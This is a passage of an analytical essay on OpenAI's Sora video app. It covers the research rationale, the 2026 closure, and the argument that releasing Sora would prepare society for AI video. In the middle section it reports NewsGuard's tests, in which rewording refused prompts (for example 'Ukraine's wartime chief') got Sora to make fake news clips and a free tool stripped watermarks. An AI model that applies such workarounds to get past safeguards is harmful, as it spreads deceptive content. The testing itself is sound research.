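Altman's comparison with ChatGPT suggests that Sora might have advanced research through feedback from its users. He said that ChatGPT had helped OpenAI build better models and understand how people want to use them, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) still counts real-world feedback among the benefits of wide adoption. Sora's users could have helped by rejecting clips in which a hand passed through a table, but their likes and remixes mostly showed what they found funny. Sora's own model had also generated every clip in the feed, so the clips contained little about the physical world that the model had not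 already learned. Ordinary video platforms give their owners a better source of such information. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) attributes the lead of ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou in video models partly to the new footage that people upload to TikTok, YouTube and Kwai.

The doubters were wrong about ChatGPT, but that is one case, and people remember it because ChatGPT succeeded. ChatGPT also gave OpenAI feedback from hundreds of millions of people, while Sora peaked at about a million daily users.

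OpenAI then cancelled training runs for new video models and moved the Sora team to simulating the physical world for robotics. These decisions suggest that it believed in world models but did not need the app to study them. No research result that depended on the app has become public, although robotics research is slow and one may still appear.

### The closure

In mid-March 2026 Fidji Simo told OpenAI's employees that the company would pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. By then it had reportedly moved the app's chips to Spud.

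OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April and the API, through which other companies' software could use the model, on 24 September. In a farewell message quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), it told users, "What you made with Sora mattered." In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, the company gave focus and growing demand for compute as its reasons. It also ruled out putting Sora into ChatGPT because it needed the compute more urgently elsewhere, according to an internal memo reported in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*.

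OpenAI described the decision to shut down Sora in somewhat different terms. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company puts compute where it will bring the greatest long-term economic value. Altman gave a reason closer to the mission on the podcast *Mostly Human* in early April. According to Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), he said that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He added that three or six months earlier he had not expected AI agents to be so close to something "very big and important".

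OpenAI did not link the closure to Altman's launch promise to discontinue Sora if it failed its users. It announced the closure six days before the six-month mark, so nobody could have applied the test as he worded it. The company does not appear to have published any results from its wellbeing polls.

Altman came closest to the subject on the podcast, when he said that video generation in ChatGPT could encourage addictive behaviour as social media does. He gave this as a reason for not adding the feature, but still called the choice a "very tough resourcing call". In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman had got hooked on TikTok while studying it for Sora. According to the headline, OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary gives the reason as compute.

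Sora may yet return. Later in 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI had a plan to bring it back.

Critics had said that Sora's chips had better uses. OpenAI closed the app because it had found some, which critics can read as an admission that they were right. Altman's defenders can answer that he had promised to put research first and that, when compute ran short, OpenAI gave up the app within six months, along with a possible $1 billion from Disney. They can also argue that a company that had drifted into entertainment would have tried harder to save the app.

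The critics' reading has more support, though it is easier to reach in hindsight. In October 2025, using a few per cent of its compute on an app that had reached a million downloads in five days was not an obvious mistake for OpenAI, and coding agents then improved faster than Altman had expected. The defenders are right only if research got the chips, but OpenAI reportedly gave them to Spud. Coding agents do speed up AI research, so Altman's talk of automated researchers was not just an excuse. But OpenAI was choosing by economic value, according to the spokeswoman's account.

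## The defence that the app would prepare society for AI video

Altman also argued that releasing Sora would help prepare society for AI video, a reason that did not depend on the app making money or helping research. He told a16z that "society and technology have to co-evolve" and that "you can't just drop the thing at the end". He said video models would very soon be able to deepfake anyone, and that the world needed to see where video was going because it moves people more than text does. As an example, he said that before ChatGPT came out, people told OpenAI that AGI was not happening or that they did not care, but afterwards "they really cared".

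Bill Peebles told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI did not want to be "dropping bombshells on the world" after each breakthrough. He expected later versions of Sora to contain digital copies of people that would do tasks and report back, and he wanted society to start working out "the rules of the road" before then.

This co-evolution argument needs four things to be true:

- People learn something useful from meeting AI video early.
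- Norms and rules change in time.
- Early release does less harm than a later shock would.
- A social feed prepares people better than a demonstration or a limited tool.

Without the claim about the feed, the argument could justify releasing Sora 2 in some form, but not the social app that critics objected to.

### Release in steps

OpenAI had used a version of this argument since 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while outside partners studied how extremists might misuse it and how readers responded to its text. OpenAI found little misuse and hoped the delay had helped the public get used to a world where "it is prudent to mistrust everything they read a little more".

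OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* turned this practice into a general policy. The company wrote that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman made the same point in his essay *Three Observations*, giving the co-evolution of society and technology as one reason for launching products "early and often".

OpenAI later changed its account of GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's initial refusal to release the model as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that the launch was "100% consistent" with the current policy, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). The disagreement matters for Sora because, if GPT-2 is the precedent, releasing in steps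 means holding back the strongest version while people study a weaker one. OpenAI's later account makes it easier to justify releasing each new system when it is ready and learning from how people use it.

The first Sora came out in December 2024 as a website for paying ChatGPT subscribers, and only a small group of testers could upload pictures of people. In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI already justified the release as giving society time to "co-develop norms and safeguards". Sora 2 followed almost ten months later, slightly longer than the whole GPT-2 release took. That interval is respectable by the standard of *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which estimates that serious research on social effects takes anywhere from several weeks to years.

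But OpenAI then released a more realistic model, sound, cameos and a social network on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the steps were now limited invitations, a ban on video uploads, and restrictions on uploading photorealistic pictures of people. The app spread so quickly that outsiders had little time to study one step before the next.

### What could people learn?

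Altman let anyone use his cameo. Axios reported that the early clips that spread included one of him shoplifting computer chips from Target and another of him watching a parade of Pokémon and hoping that Nintendo would not sue. These clips are good examples for the co-evolution argument because Altman had agreed to the use of his likeness, hardly anyone would mistake them for news, and viewers could see at once how convincing a fake face and voice had become.

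It is harder to learn from a clip that is meant to deceive. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how easily Sora would make such clips. Two analysts ran the test on 14 October (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). They took 20 false claims that had recently spread online, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's rules were supposed to block those. When Sora refused a prompt, they reworded it up to twice.

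Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including all five that came from Russian influence operations. It made 11 of the 16 at the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. A free online tool removed the watermark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur. In OpenAI's own safety tests before the launch, Sora's safeguards had blocked at least 95% of unsafe videos in each of six categories, such as nudity and violence, but none of the categories covered false news reports.

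The 80% figure is rough because it is based on only 20 prompts from one fortnight, and the analysts made repeated attempts. It also measures how easily Sora made the videos, not how many people would believe them. NewsGuard had only an anecdote about whether people believed Sora videos. Three clips that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to think they were real even though they still had the watermark.

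Viewers could not rely on chatbots to detect the videos either. In a later NewsGuard test with 20 Sora videos, reported by The Decoder, Grok failed to identify 95% as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) reports that these videos had no watermarks and that the chatbots sometimes confirmed that the invented events had happened.

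Neither test measured whether people get better at spotting fakes after using an app like Sora. A study of that question would have to include real videos as well as fake ones, because a person can catch more fakes simply by becoming more suspicious. Suppose someone judges 50 fake clips and 50 real ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Correct overall |
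|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the app | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 75% |
| After using the app | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |

This person now catches ten more fakes but also calls fifteen more real clips fake, which makes them worse at telling the two apart. Because most footage of news events is still real, their accuracy would fall more outside the test.

Disinformation researchers call one result of such suspicion the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. Experts told NPR that this problem was now more acute than ever. One commentator noticed within days of the launch that they no longer assumed a video on X was real without further evidence. Altman hoped for this adjustment, and it can help careful people, but it also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings.

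### Whose rules changed?

OpenAI did change its rules quickly. On 10 October, NewsGuard's analysts got round the ban on depicting President Zelensky by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but five days later the same prompt no longer worked.

Videos of the dead caused a larger dispute. The System Card had said that Sora would not generate public figures from text and would block real people who had not consented. It mentioned no exception for the dead, but in practice users could depict them. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes clips of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a grocery store and fleeing from police. Fortune (2025) reported that his daughter Bernice King complained. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking his likeness. OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical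 figures. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, the company kept allowing videos of other dead celebrities.

OpenAI handled film and television characters similarly. Before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, and that OpenAI did not plan to accept a single request covering all of a studio's work. Cartoon Brew reported that studios and talent agencies told their clients to opt out, and that lawyers predicted lawsuits. Three days after the launch, Altman promised owners more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before the launch, but could now "do more than just theorize".

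OpenAI has a general case for learning from use. *Language model safety and misuse* reports that people often misused the company's earlier models in ways other than those it feared most. But copyright is a poor example of something OpenAI needed to release the app to learn. It already required people to opt in before Sora used their faces, so it knew how to write an opt-in rule, and the studios' objections were predictable. Pressure from the studios seems to explain the change better than anything OpenAI discovered.

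Other rules became looser. At launch OpenAI promised that every video would carry a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, a digital signature in the file that records where it came from. The forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reported that subscribers to the $200 plan could download videos without the visible mark, and it disputed the claim about metadata, but it relied on one user's test of the files. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* allowed users to upload photographs of real people if they stated that they had consent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates that document to 23 March, the day before OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

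Nearly all of these changes were corrections OpenAI made to its own product. They were worth having, but they were not what Altman meant by society adapting. Sora's filters did nothing about clips from other companies' models, and they stopped mattering to the public when the app closed. Adaptation would mean changes that outlast the product, such as newsrooms checking where footage came from, a law on likenesses, or a habit of looking for a second source.

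The entertainment industry came closest to fitting this defence. Altman told a16z that rights holders had reacted very differently to video than to images, and that some worried OpenAI would use their characters too little. By December Disney had agreed to license characters for Sora, although the deal later fell through. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes a precedent in YouTube, which was full of pirated material until a lawsuit pushed it to check every upload. But studios and the King estate have lawyers, and people without them had less influence. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos on Sora and linked them to the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate".

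### Would the shock have come anyway?

A former engineer thought someone else would have released Sora if OpenAI hadn't, and OpenAI's defenders could similarly argue that the public would have encountered convincing fakes anyway. But NPR noted that personalised AI clips took off only with Sora.

Even if the defenders are right, their point weakens the co-evolution argument as well as the charge. If a rival would have released a similar app six months later, Sora brought both the harm and the preparation forward by six months. OpenAI deserves credit only if the public's introduction to such videos was gentler than it would otherwise have been.

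There is a reasonable case for this defence. OpenAI required consent for cameos and tried to block living public figures, while some video generators already on the market had no such limits. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former TikTok safety manager, expected somebody to release a Sora-like app with no safety rules before long. If she was right, it was better for people to encounter the milder version first. But a hit app also gives competitors a reason to hurry and to loosen their own rules.

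It is unclear how bad a later shock would have been. The commentator whose habits changed doubted that fake videos would do much to spread false beliefs, arguing that misinformation depends more on demand than on supply, because people share what supports their side, even if it is a crude fake. NewsGuard's evidence fits this view better than its headline suggests. All 20 claims had spread before the analysts asked Sora to illustrate them, one with only a blurry, cropped picture of a toddler whom immigration officers had supposedly detained. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was more worried. He thought that the world had "declared victory too early" over AI's effect on elections, since the 2024 vote came before the better image tools.

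If demand is the main limit, Sora did less harm than its critics feared, but society also had less of a shock to prepare for. The demand argument does not apply in the same way to the liar's dividend, because a guilty person can dismiss real footage as fake as long as the public knows fakes are possible. More exposure to AI video may make that problem worse.

### Why a feed?

In March 2024 OpenAI had applied the co-evolution argument to synthetic voices, preparing the public for them without a mass release. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI tested it with a small group of partners and published samples, but declined to release it widely. In the announcement, the company urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and called for public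 education and better ways to trace where recordings came from. It wrote that people should understand where the technology was going, "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

Altman could reply that people ignore demonstrations. OpenAI had talked about AGI for years, and by his account few people cared until they could try ChatGPT. That is a good reason to let the public use a video model. But ChatGPT had no social feed, so its success supports opening something like the first Sora to more people.

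A feed reaches people who would never open a video generator and shows them what strangers can do with one. But every clip in Sora's feed was AI-generated, so viewers never had to decide whether one was real, which limited the feed's value as training in spotting fakes. People faced that decision on other platforms, where reposted Sora clips appeared among genuine footage. OpenAI also chose clips for their potential to inspire remixes, a criterion with no obvious connection to teaching caution.

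OpenAI also did not give preparing society as its main reason for building a social app. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the Sora team wrote that they "had a blast" putting themselves in videos, and that it felt like the next step in communication after emojis and voice notes. Dimson's account of the app's origins was also mostly about remixes and friends. Peebles and Altman may have believed the co-evolution argument, since OpenAI had made it for years, but the argument explains when OpenAI released Sora better than it explains why Sora was a social app.

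The defence is stronger for the app's social features than for its feed. Peebles wanted people to work out rules for digital copies of themselves, and they can hardly do that alone. Someone who lets a friend use their face, dislikes the result and withdraws permission has learned something that a demonstration could not teach. Cameos made this possible, and they could have worked without an endless feed of strangers' videos.
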